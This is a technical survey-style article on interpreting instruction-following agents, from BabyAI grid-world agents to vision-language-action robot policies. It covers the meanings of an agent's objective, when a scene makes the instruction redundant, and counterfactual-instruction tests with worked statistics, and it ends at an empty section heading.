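# Interpretability of reinforcement-learning agents that follow natural-language instructions

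## Instruction-following agents and what their objective can mean

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that receives a task in ordinary language, observes its surroundings and acts to carry out the task. It might move through a grid on a screen or drive the motors of a robot arm. Interpretability researchers try to establish which objective an agent is actually pursuing by studying its behaviour and the numbers inside the neural network that controls it.

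*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes language-conditional learning, where the text is part of the task, from language-assisted learning, where the text helps the agent with the task, as a game manual does. Instruction following is language-conditional. Older systems parsed the instruction into a formal language that a person could read. Since the arrival of deep learning, systems have commonly turned both the instruction and the observation into vectors and used those to choose the agent's actions. People can't interpret these vectors without further tools.

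### The policy and its training

An agent's policy, usually written π(a | o, ℓ), gives the probability that it takes action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. In the running example, ℓ is "go to the green ball before the green box", o is the part of a room that the agent has in view, and a is a move such as "turn left" or "go forward". The observation rarely shows the whole state s of the environment, so many agents have a memory. For these agents, o stands for everything observed so far.

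If ℓ stays fixed, π is an ordinary policy for a single task. A different ℓ in the same room should lead to different behaviour, but the notation doesn't guarantee this. A policy can be instruction-blind, meaning that its network receives the instruction but produces the same actions whatever the instruction is.

Reward is a number that the environment returns during training to score the agent's behavior. It depends on the instruction as well as the state and the action, R(s, a, ℓ), because walking up to the ball may be rewarded under one instruction but not another. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a platform of small grid worlds, gives a reward only when the agent completes the whole instruction. The reward is 1 − 0.9·n/N, where n is the number of steps taken and N is the maximum allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes in 20 earns 0.82 and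 one that finishes in 80 earns 0.28.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. In policy-gradient methods, the agent acts, and the training program computes the advantage Aₜ by subtracting an estimate of the return expected at that point from the return that followed the action. The program then shifts the network's weights along the average of Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ), which makes actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the variant used to train most of the grid-world agents below, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

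Imitation learning trains an agent on demonstrations instead of a reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the weights until the policy gives high probability to the action the demonstrator took at each step, given the same observation and instruction. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is at least a written statement of what training favoured, but someone inspecting a cloned agent has only the demonstrations, and any rule that reproduces the demonstrated actions fits them equally well.

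### Four things called the objective

The running example is slightly shortened from *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni, 2020). An agent stands in a room that contains a green ball and a green box. There are four candidate answers to the question of what its objective is, and they may differ.

The objective can mean the text of the instruction, which names two objects and an order. It leaves everything else open, including the route, the speed, and what to do if a locked door is in the way. BabyAI relies on this openness. The instruction "go to a red door" covers any red door in the environment, and an agent may have to find a key that its instruction doesn't mention.

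The reward, unlike the instruction, is computed by program code that runs during training. In van der Meer and colleagues' environment, an agent that reaches the box before the ball fails the instruction and gets no reward, so the code agrees with the text. But BabyAI's standard formula also gives a larger reward for finishing quickly, which the instruction doesn't mention. Reward code can also miss a requirement that is in the instruction, if its author forgot to check for it.

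The current objective is the part of the instruction that the agent is working on at a given time step. In the example, it is the ball until the agent has visited the ball, and the box from then on. Van der Meer and colleagues computed it automatically from the instruction and a record of the visits so far, and used the results as labels for a classifier that predicts the current objective from the network's internal activity. These labels give the part that an obedient agent would be working on, so the label is still "green ball" if the agent is heading for the box first. Some instructions do not specify a single current objective. In BabyAI, two tasks joined by "and" may be done in either order, so both are legitimate current objectives until one is complete.

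The learned goal is what the policy actually brings about across situations. Suppose that in every training room the ball was nearer to the agent than the box. A policy that visits the nearest green object first would then collect as much reward as a policy that respects the word "before", and the text, the reward and the labels would fit both policies throughout training. The two would differ only in a room where the box was nearer. There, the nearest-object policy would walk competently to the box first, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. "Learned goal" here describes only behaviour. Whether the network contains a representation of that goal is a separate question that needs separate evidence.

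For agents trained by imitation, the demonstrations take the place of the reward in this scheme. The other three senses carry over unchanged.

### Three kinds of agent

The smallest agents in this literature are networks that start from random weights and learn entirely within one environment. A typical example is the BabyAI baseline, which Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained both by PPO and by imitation. A recurrent network (a GRU) encodes the instruction word by word into a vector. A convolutional network processes the view and combines it with the instruction at two points, where the instruction vector rescales and shifts the visual features (a technique called FiLM). The result passes into a second recurrent network (an LSTM), which serves as memory. One output layer, the action head or actor, uses the memory to produce the action probabilities, and another, the critic, uses it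 to estimate future reward, which PPO needs. Van der Meer and colleagues used PPO to train the smaller of the two published versions, whose LSTM has 128 units.

Those 128 numbers are a hidden state, the vector of activations at one layer of the network at one time step. Each such vector is a point in a 128-dimensional space called the latent space. As the agent walks to the ball and then to the box, its hidden state traces a path through that space, and much of interpretability consists of working out what can be learned from the position along the path. In this small agent, the LSTM is the obvious place to look, because everything the agent retains from earlier steps has to pass through it.

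Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are far larger. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define a VLA as a system that requires visual observations and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands for a robot. This excludes systems in which a language model only picks from a list of ready-made skills. They credit Google's RT-2 with setting the pattern of taking a vision-language model pretrained on internet data, called the backbone, and training it further on robot data. RT-2's open successor, OpenVLA, expresses actions as tokens in the language model's own vocabulary. Many later VLAs, including the recent *Qwen-VLA* (2026) and *VLAFlow* (2026), add a separate module for motor commands, called the action expert. *Qwen-VLA* argues that this split lets the expert specialise in fine, fast movement while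 the backbone keeps its pretrained abilities.

Most action experts of this kind learn by flow matching. Training takes a short sequence of demonstrated actions, x₁, and a sample of random noise, x₀, and blends them into (1 − τ)·x₀ + τ·x₁ for a random τ between 0 and 1. The expert receives the blend, τ and the output of the backbone, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated actions. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps. The expert therefore represents the distribution π(a | o, ℓ) only implicitly, through the range of actions it produces from different noise samples, and does not output a list of probabilities.

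Models differ in how the instruction reaches the actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two well-known designs. In π0.5, an action expert of 300 million parameters runs alongside a backbone of about 3 billion, and the two share their attention layers, in which one position of a network takes in information from others. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 instead feeds the finished output of its backbone into an action module of 32 layers, which alternate between attending to that output and attending to the actions being generated. By default, only every fourth layer has access to the language tokens. In both designs, the action component receives the instruction only through the backbone, so if the backbone loses a distinction, such as that between "before" and "after", the robot's movements cannot reflect it.

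Both designs are transformers, and "the hidden state" is less specific in a transformer than in an LSTM. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each input token, whether a word, an image patch or an action being prepared, and updates every vector at each layer. Anyone reporting a result about a VLA's hidden states therefore has to specify the layer and the tokens, and whether they belong to the backbone or the expert.

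According to Kawaharazuka and colleagues, most VLAs learn by supervised imitation in two stages: pretraining on large, mixed data, then post-training on a smaller, cleaner set for a particular robot or task. Reinforcement learning usually enters as a further stage, with task success or failure as the reward. *SRPO* (2025), which proposes such a stage, describes the field as increasingly turning to reinforcement learning because supervised post-training generalises poorly. A VLA may therefore have been trained with or without reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning may have left its weights unchanged. For example, DSRL, a method in Kawaharazuka and colleagues' review, keeps every weight of the VLA fixed and learns only which noise to start from. The agent's behaviour changes, but its hidden layers are still those of the imitation-trained model.

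The remaining group consists of language models that learn to act by reinforcement learning. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) used FLAN-T5, a pretrained text model with 780 million parameters, as the whole policy in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the prompt contains the goal, a text description of what the agent can see, and the six available commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". The model scores each command by its probability as a continuation of the prompt, which is the product of its token probabilities. The program normalises the six scores into a distribution and samples the action from it. PPO then adjusts the language model itself according to the reward.

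A pretrained language model trained as an agent has no separate instruction encoder. The instruction "Go to the green ball before the green box" arrives in the same stream of text as the observation "you see a green box 2 steps forward", so an inspector cannot isolate the instruction by picking out a module. However, the model already had some representation of "before" when its training as an agent began, whereas the BabyAI network had to learn the word from reward alone.

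### BabyAI

Most of the evidence on small agents comes from BabyAI. Its worlds are two-dimensional grids containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours, and the largest are three-by-three mazes of rooms. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it and receives the type and colour of each object there as symbols. It therefore has to do little perception, and the difficulty lies in language, exploration and memory.

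The instructions are written in the Baby Language, a small subset of English generated by a formal grammar. Its four verbs are "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put next to". Descriptions can include a colour and a location relative to the agent ("behind you"), and the connectors "and", "then" and "after you" join several tasks into one instruction. The grammar yields 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. Van der Meer and colleagues created their own levels with the connector "before", which the original grammar lacks, and the modifiers "twice" and "thrice", which require the agent to revisit an object after the environment has shuffled the objects around.

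Every sentence has an exact meaning, so a program called the verifier can check whether a sequence of actions fulfilled the instruction, and researchers can label the current objective automatically. The platform also includes a hand-written bot that solves every level and can produce unlimited demonstrations, so researchers can train the same network by reward or by imitation and compare the results.

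BabyAI's 19 levels range from a single room to mazes with locked doors and compound instructions. The easiest level, GoToObj, places a single object in an empty room. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent can solve it without understanding language, since there is nowhere else to go. In GoToLocal, the room also contains distractors, so the agent needs the instruction to know which object to go to. The agent also needs the instruction in the running example, because a green ball and a green box are both in view and the instruction could name either.

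### LIBERO

The same issue is harder to see in LIBERO, a common test bed for VLAs, and has larger consequences there. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark in *LIBERO* to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tabletop and household tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with an instruction, a scene and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the arm remotely. A logical formula over the simulator's state defines success. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl inside it. The original policies learned by behavioural cloning, so this formula was not part of their loss function, but Liu and colleagues used success rates to choose which saved version of each policy to keep.

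Three suites have ten tasks each, and each suite varies only spatial relations, only objects or only goals. The other hundred tasks mix all three. The ten long tasks among them form LIBERO-Long, which other papers, including Wulff and Cangelosi's, call LIBERO-10. Evaluations of VLAs generally report results on these four ten-task suites.

The suites differ greatly in what the instruction has to contribute. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) worked this out for each suite by going through the task files.

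| Suite | Scenes | Goals of the ten tasks | What the language must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | ten different goals | the goal itself |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | always the bowl on the plate | which of two identical bowls |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | always some object in the basket | which object |
| LIBERO-Long (LIBERO-10) | 9 | ten different goals, mostly compound | little: the scene fixes the task |

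In LIBERO-Goal the robot always faces the same stove, cabinet, bowl, plate and wine bottle, so only the instruction, such as "turn on the stove" or "put the bowl on the plate", identifies the task. LIBERO-Long has the longest and most elaborate instructions of the four LIBERO suites, such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", but eight of its nine scenes occur with only one task. In those eight, a policy that recognises the scene can do the task without using the instruction.

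The entries for Object and Spatial apply to an observer seeing the scene for the first time. But each Object scene has only one task, so a policy trained on all ten tasks could in principle memorise which item goes into the basket in each scene and never use the item's name. The Spatial tasks differ in their initial arrangement, which might also let the policy identify the task without the instruction. Only the LIBERO-Goal tasks share both objects and layout, so the instruction is the only input that distinguishes them.

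## Why instructions make an agent easier to explain, and why they make it harder

An agent that learned by reinforcement learning to reach the exit of a maze, without instructions, has nothing in its input that names a goal. An inspector has to think up candidates ("the exit", "the top right corner", "the only green tile") and may never think of the right one. An instruction-following agent is given a sentence that states the intended goal. This sentence gives the inspector a first candidate to test, but it can also mislead the inspector about what the agent is doing.

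### What an inspector gains

An instruction narrows the hypotheses about what the agent is trying to reach. "Go to the green ball before the green box" mentions two objects, so an obedient agent is heading for one or the other at any given step. A whole BabyAI level allows more targets, but at most 24, since there are four types of object in six colours. Van der Meer and colleagues drew the labels for their classifier from such a list. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict some property from hidden states, need labels like these to learn from. The labels are coarse, though. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that naming the current target does not justify individual moves, such as a left turn on the way to the ball.

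An inspector can also give the agent a counterfactual instruction, which is a changed instruction in an unchanged scene. For example, the inspector can keep the agent on the same square of the same room and replace "before" with "after". Any systematic change in the agent's route is then due to that word. The maze agent can't be tested this way, because moving the exit also changes the scene, and changing the reward requires retraining, which produces a different network.

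A network that follows many instructions also has to represent its goal in activations that change with the instruction, so there is reason to expect something worth finding in them. If two instructions lead to different actions from the same observations, some activations between input and action must differ, because the weights and observations are the same. The maze agent always has the same goal, so its fixed weights can encode that goal without any activation that varies with it.

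The variable need not last, however. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained language models that write code, not reinforcement-learning agents in an environment. Their prompts listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. In a model with 64 layers, they found 122 attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) whose combined output encodes the next sub-task. They took this output from three tokens before the model began writing the operation in Python and inserted it into the model's processing of a C++ program. In about 87% of cases, the model then wrote at least a nontrivial part of the same operation in C++.

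The encoding persisted while the model wrote the operation, even though a transformer has no recurrent memory and can't pass a state along through more tokens than it has layers left. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly recomputes the sub-task by comparing the task description with the code written so far. As evidence, they showed that changing what the attention heads read from the task description halfway through an operation made the model switch to a different sub-task.

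The BabyAI network could work in a similar way. The instruction vector reaches its visual layers at every step, so the LSTM doesn't have to store the instruction, but it must record whether the agent has visited the ball, since the room looks much the same afterwards. Because the action head receives only the LSTM's output, the current objective has to affect that output whenever the ball and the box require different moves. When both lie straight ahead, the hidden state may not distinguish the two objectives.

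Success on the task does not guarantee that the network keeps such a record. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines agents that must steer a hidden automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state according to the symbols it receives, into an accepting state. The study measures reward separately from the agent's knowledge of the hidden state, and argues that the relation between them depends partly on how much the observations reveal about the state. An instruction with "before" resembles a small automaton with two states, "ball not yet visited" and "ball visited". If a visible cue showed whether the ball had been visited, an agent could succeed without remembering the visit.

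Finally, instructions give people and the agent a shared vocabulary. An inspector can label a pattern of activations "green ball", but would have to work out a description for a pattern in the maze agent. This matters most for robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that researchers can relate a language model's internal states to the readable words it produces, whereas a vision-language-action model produces motor commands. The instruction is then the main text available for naming the model's internal states. In reinforcement learning, the shared vocabulary is usually small. Luketina and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used synthetic language, generated from a simple grammar and a limited set of words. This makes meanings easy to check, but it is unclear how well the methods would work with ordinary speech.

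### Justification and interpretation

When an agent is instructed to walk to the green ball and does so, the instruction seems like the obvious explanation, even if the agent's policy didn't use it.

Van der Meer and colleagues distinguish justification from interpretation, following a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton. A justification is a reason for a decision that need not be connected to how the agent works, so people can produce one for a system that nobody understands, without retraining it or examining its internals. An interpretation is inherent to the agent and should reflect how the agent arrived at its decision. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which relies on the same survey, defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, and interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand what caused the decision. In an example from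 *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), a self-driving car might justify stopping for a pedestrian as the lawful and safe thing to do. This doesn't explain how the car turned its camera images into braking.

In a room where the ball is nearer than the box, the nearest-object policy goes to the ball first. Saying "The instruction put the ball first" fully justifies this route but is a false interpretation of it, because the distance determined the route and the word "before" had no effect.

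The probe's labels are also justifications, because the labelling program computes them without using the network. A probe that predicts these labels from hidden states is closer to an interpretation, because its evidence comes from inside the agent. But it isn't an interpretation until someone shows that the action head uses the information the probe detects.

This mistake is easy to make with an instruction-following agent because, unlike the maze agent, it has been given an instruction that fits its behaviour. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) describes an "illusion of instruction following" in VLAs trained by imitation and traces it to the training data.

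### When the scene gives the task away

Robot data often come from an operator who repeats one task in one fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) also train robots by imitation. In *CAST*, they expect a policy to use language only when the instruction gives information about the action that the observation doesn't. Information theory can quantify this added information.

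The conditional entropy H(ℓ | o) is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains for someone who can see the scene. It is 0 bits if the scene settles the task and 1 bit if it leaves two equally likely tasks. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o) is the amount that the instruction reveals about the demonstrated action beyond what the observation reveals. It is symmetric, so it is also the amount that the action reveals about the instruction, and an action can't remove more uncertainty than there was:

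I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the training loss of imitation-trained VLAs. In the ideal case, the loss falls to H(a | o, ℓ) for a policy that uses both the scene and the instruction, and to H(a | o) for a policy that sees only the scene. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the loss by I(a; ℓ | o), which is at most H(ℓ | o) and so is small when the scene nearly determines the instruction. The argument follows *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), which also concludes that the part of a network that brings in the language can be small, since it has so little information to add.

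An invented example shows how little this can be. Suppose that 90% of the training scenes allow one task and 10% allow two equally likely tasks. Then

H(task | scene) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bit.

Suppose only one task is available in 90% of the scenes. A policy with perfect motor skills can ignore the instruction and still complete the task in all of those scenes. If it guesses correctly in half of the others, its success rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, which most people would take as good evidence that the robot follows instructions.

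In imitation learning, the penalty per training example can be even smaller. Suppose each demonstration lasts 100 steps and the robot commits to one of the two objects at the first step. After that, its movement shows which task it is doing, so a policy that ignores the instruction can predict the remaining 99 actions as well as one that uses it. The 0.1-bit penalty applies only to the first step, so it averages 0.001 bit per step over the demonstration.

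For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the penalty for ignoring the instruction is lost reward, and the bound on the imitation loss doesn't apply directly. In the same example, an instruction-blind policy misses 5% of the successes it could have had. All of its avoidable failures come from the ambiguous scenes. The reward in those scenes favours the action that matches the instruction, so enough training might still teach the agent to use the instruction, but only one episode in ten contains such a scene.

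The penalty for ignoring the instruction grows quickly as scenes become more ambiguous. In van der Meer and colleagues' simplest level, the instruction names two randomly chosen objects in order, and an agent that ignored it would succeed at most about 50% of the time. Their PPO-trained agent succeeded in practically every episode, so it must have been using the instruction. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene. If the tasks are equally common, the instruction has to supply log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores it can succeed at most 10% of the time. Lian and colleagues trained a policy there without instructions, and it succeeded 9.8% of the time.

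What matters is whether the instructions call for different actions, and Glossop and colleagues derive a lower bound that makes this precise. Let ℓᵃ be a short command that describes the action, such as "turn left". Then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o).

If one of two equally likely tasks starts with a left turn and the other with a right turn, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the instruction contributes 1 bit. If both tasks start with "go forward", the bound is 0 at that step, and the instruction may not matter until the routes diverge. Glossop and colleagues present this as a simple conceptual model of language following, not a law, and that caution seems appropriate.

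All of this shows that ignoring the instruction can be cheap, which isn't the same as showing that training will produce a policy that ignores it. Xu and colleagues need a further assumption, that gradient descent tends towards the simpler function, and a function of the scene alone is simpler. Lian and colleagues go further and claim that vanishing mutual information prevents the model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene conveys. That is too strong. Their own starting point is Bayes' rule:

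π(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o) · p(ℓ | o, a) / p(ℓ | o)

When the scene determines the instruction, both probabilities of ℓ are 1 and the policy reduces to p(a | o), which is their conclusion. But this holds only for that instruction. For any other, both probabilities are 0 and the formula is undefined, so the training data do not determine what the robot does when someone asks for something new in a familiar scene. A pretrained backbone might supply the right response, but only a test of the trained policy can show whether it does.

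### Difficulties inside the network

A probe that recovers "green ball" and "green box" from the output of BabyAI's instruction encoder only recovers information the experimenter supplied. The probe would often succeed on an untrained encoder too, because random weights tend to keep different inputs distinct. The agent's current objective is a better target for a probe, since it changes from the ball to the box while the text stays the same. But even if a network encodes the instruction or the progress made on it, it may make little use of either when it selects actions.

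A negative result is no more conclusive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. The model encoded its position and the goal's location only roughly and in a non-linear form, which a linear probe could miss. When the model reasoned, its internal states shifted from encoding these spatial cues towards encoding its next action, so the result can also depend on when researchers probe the model.

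An agent may attach different meanings to words than people do. If every green object in training were a ball and every ball were green, the rewards would fit equally well whether "green ball" meant a green thing, a ball, or both. The BabyAI network learns only from such regularities, and an agent may respond to colour where a person would mean shape. VLAs start from a backbone already trained on the words, but Xu and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which most VLAs treated instructions as task identifiers rather than descriptions. A robot trained on the ten LIBERO-Goal sentences might treat them as ten arbitrary codes. It would then respond correctly whenever one familiar sentence was swapped for another, and fail only when someone combined the familiar words in a new way.

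The backbone also gives researchers much more to inspect than the 128 units of the BabyAI agent's memory. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines five VLAs with between 450 million and 7 billion parameters, alongside an 80-million-parameter robot policy that takes no language. These models learned from demonstrations. The VLAs are large partly because the backbone also processes images, but researchers still have to search all of it.

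Large networks can have spare capacity, which makes it harder to identify the components that matter. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' coding model, the 122 heads were enough to keep performance largely intact when about 93% of the heads in the upper layers were blocked from attending to the description of the next sub-task. But performance also stayed largely intact when only those 122 heads were blocked, and fell sharply only when the experimenters blocked 250. Someone who had only tried blocking the 122 heads could have dismissed them as irrelevant.

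Different parts of a robot policy can also react differently to the same kind of edit, so a result from one part may not hold for the whole policy. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that editing single internal features measurably lowered OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, such edits barely affected the backbone, but the action expert failed under nearly every method of choosing which features to edit.

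### Which checks have to come first

The case for an internal goal variable assumes that the policy follows instructions, so that assumption needs testing first. Counterfactual instructions can test it, but only in suitable scenes. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for imitation-trained VLAs, requires at least two goals that the robot could feasibly pursue, exactly one of which matches the instruction. If only one goal is feasible, a robot that carries on as before when the instruction changes may have had nothing else to do. The benchmark also scores reaching the right object separately from lifting it, so that a clumsy grip doesn't count as a misunderstood instruction.

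If changing the instruction doesn't change the agent's actions in scenes where it should, the policy is instruction-blind there. A probe might still find the instruction in the policy's hidden states, but that wouldn't explain the agent's actions. If the actions do change, some internal signal must carry the difference, and it makes sense to try to read it. A probe is most informative when the correct label changes during an episode, as it does for instructions containing "before". With a one-part instruction such as "turn on the stove", the label never changes, so a probe could score perfectly by recovering the instruction's text.

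If the probe's reading is accurate, the inspector then changes the activations that the probe relies on and observes whether the agent heads for the other object. This intervention can show whether the agent acts on the information the probe detects or whether the probe's label merely fits the activations. Some agents also state their objective in words. It is best to examine these statements after the intervention, because a fluent statement may be only a justification, and the inspector needs independent evidence to compare it with.

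The learned goal is checked last because the earlier checks take their candidate objectives from the instruction. An agent may have learned to go to the nearest green object, which is not one of those candidates. A probe that must choose between "ball" and "box" will output one of them at every step, even if the policy selects objects by distance. To detect such a goal, an inspector has to think of it and test the agent in new situations where that goal and the instruction call for different actions.

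## Testing whether behaviour depends on the instruction

Before looking inside a policy, an inspector should test whether changing the instruction changes what the policy does. The test requires scenes in which the agent could carry out at least two different instructions, and enough runs to tell a real effect from chance. It doesn't require access to the network's internals. Nearly all published results come from vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained by imitation, so they may not apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

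### The procedure

Suppose a table holds a bowl and a bottle, and the robot can pick up either. The inspector saves the starting state, including the position of every object and the pose of the arm, and restores it before each run. Many VLAs also generate their actions from random noise, so *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) writes the policy as π(o, ℓ; ξ), where ξ is the random seed. If the inspector also fixes ξ in a deterministic simulator, a policy that ignores the instruction makes the same movements every time, so any difference between two runs comes from the instruction. A real robot never repeats a movement exactly, so the inspector also has to repeat the same instruction to see how often the robot changes target even when the instruction stays the same.

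Each scene then runs under five instructions.

| Condition | Example | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "pick up the bowl" | inability to do the task, if the robot reaches and lifts the bowl |
| Reworded | "lift the bowl" | dependence on one exact sentence, if the robot still goes to the bowl |
| Swapped | "pick up the bottle" | instruction-blindness, if the robot now goes to the bottle |
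| Absent object | "pick up the banana" | a grasp that starts whatever the text says, if the robot holds back |
| Empty | no text | success from the scene alone, if the robot no longer picks up the bowl |

Swapping the instruction is the most important test, and the other conditions mainly help to interpret its result. A policy that still succeeds under every rewording may have learned what the sentences mean, or it may ignore them. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares rewordings with wrong instructions for three policies on the four LIBERO suites. Rewording lowered success only where much of that success depended on the instruction. The original OpenVLA, fine-tuned on the same ten sentences that each suite uses for evaluation, lost 38 percentage points when they were reworded. Further training on paraphrases removed the loss but did not change how much the policy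 relied on the instruction.

A rewording for a small BabyAI agent must use only words the agent has learned. For example, a researcher could change "go to the ball, then go to the box" to "go to the box after you go to the ball", which keeps the meaning but reverses the order in which the objects are mentioned.

An empty instruction is unlike anything in most training sets, so a change in behaviour may only be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Unchanged behaviour is more informative, because a robot that still picks up the bowl without an instruction didn't need one. Testing with an instruction that names an absent object has a similar weakness, because the sensible response is to do nothing, but demonstrations normally show a robot doing something.

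For every run, the inspector records which object the robot reached first. Task success alone is not enough, because when the instruction asks for the bottle, dropping the bottle and lifting the bowl both count as failures.

When one part of a multi-part instruction changes, an agent may be right to carry on as before. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, changed instructions while a robot was carrying them out. The robot kept approaching the same cube when they changed only the destination plate, but turned to the new cube when they changed which cube to move. Likewise, replacing "box" in "go to the green ball before the green box" should not affect the agent's behaviour until it has visited the ball.

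### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a robot faces 100 scenes, each with an object A that its policy often handled in training and an object B that it could also reach. When told to reach A, the robot reaches A in 90 scenes. When told to reach B, it reaches B in 30, still goes to A in 60, and reaches neither in 10. With no instruction, it reaches A in 70.

The share that follows the swapped instruction is p = 30/100 = 30%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for such a share, with n = 100 and z = 1.96:

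[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = 22% to 40%.

The robot reached one of the two objects in 90 runs and neither in the other 10. It chose B, the correct object, in 30 of those 90 runs, or 33% (24% to 44%), so it went to the wrong object twice as often as to the right one.

The policy is not instruction-blind, though. A blind policy would reach A equally often under both instructions, and this one reached A in 90 of 100 scenes under the first and 60 under the second. If b is the number of scenes where it reached A only under the first instruction, and c the number where it did so only under the second, the standard error of this 30-point difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, with n = 100. Here b − c = 30, and c is at most 10 because the policy missed A in only 10 scenes under the first instruction. The 95% margin of error is therefore between ±9 and ±13 points, much smaller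 than the difference itself.

The totals show only that the robot reached both A when told A and B when told B in at least 90 + 30 − 100 = 20 scenes and at most 30. The share of scenes passed both ways, called the paired success rate, is the hardest score to get by luck. With the seed fixed, a policy that ignores the instruction scores zero because it does the same thing both times. The inspector should therefore record the results for each scene.

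The robot reached A in 70 runs without an instruction, so it tends to go to A in this scene even when A isn't named. Naming A raised that count by 20, and naming B lowered it by only 10. To interpret the 30 runs in which the robot reached B after B was named, the inspector also needs to know how often it reaches B without an instruction. If it did so in all 30 of the other no-instruction runs, naming B didn't raise the rate at all, but if it never did, naming B raised the rate from 0 to 30%.

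This policy would have a 90% success rate on a benchmark that only included instructions for A. All these intervals assume that the 100 scenes are independent. They would be too narrow if the scenes were ten layouts, each in ten slightly shifted versions.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

Real VLAs can behave much like the invented one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, which gives robots new but feasible instructions in LIBERO's scene layouts. Its 50 tasks form four suites. In CF-Spatial, the targets are objects that were only background in training, and in CF-Object, they are objects other than the usual target. CF-Long has longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD uses objects that did not appear during fine-tuning.

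Fang and colleagues tested the official LIBERO versions of π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. They counted a run as "grounded" if the gripper touched the instructed object, even if the robot didn't finish the task. They also counted how often the robot attempted the task it had learned in that scene. With the usual instructions, all three policies succeed on more than 94% of ordinary LIBERO runs.

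| Policy | Success on ordinary LIBERO with no instruction | LIBERO-CF: touched the instructed object | LIBERO-CF: touched the old task's object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

The last two columns can overlap because a gripper may touch both objects in one run. In CF-Spatial, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of runs and the old one in 37.1%, a total of 108%. Recording only the first contact would avoid this.

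To test whether the familiar object was drawing the robots away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same. The average grounding rate of the three policies rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots could evidently reach many of the objects they had passed over. This is good evidence that the familiar object was competing with the instruction, but the rise probably overstates how much the robots used the new names, because a robot that grabbed at random would also hit the right object more often with one fewer on the table.

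On LIBERO-Goal, the same policies succeed about 96% to 98% of the time with an instruction, but without one, success falls to 10.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 3.4% for π0 and 10.2% for π0.5. So they depend heavily on the instruction in the suite where training forced them to. LIBERO-CF tests more than whether a policy depends on the instruction, because the policy never practised the new instruction in that scene. Anyone who reports a failed swap should therefore state whether the training data included the new instruction.

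Fine-tuning for a benchmark may make a model less sensitive to the instruction. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) calls this "VLA-to-VA degradation", in which the model improves its score by exploiting repeated visual patterns. The report recommends mixing in pretraining data that resemble the target domain, and introduces a separate benchmark, RoboTwin-IF, to check whether models still follow instructions.

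### Choosing a target and starting a grasp

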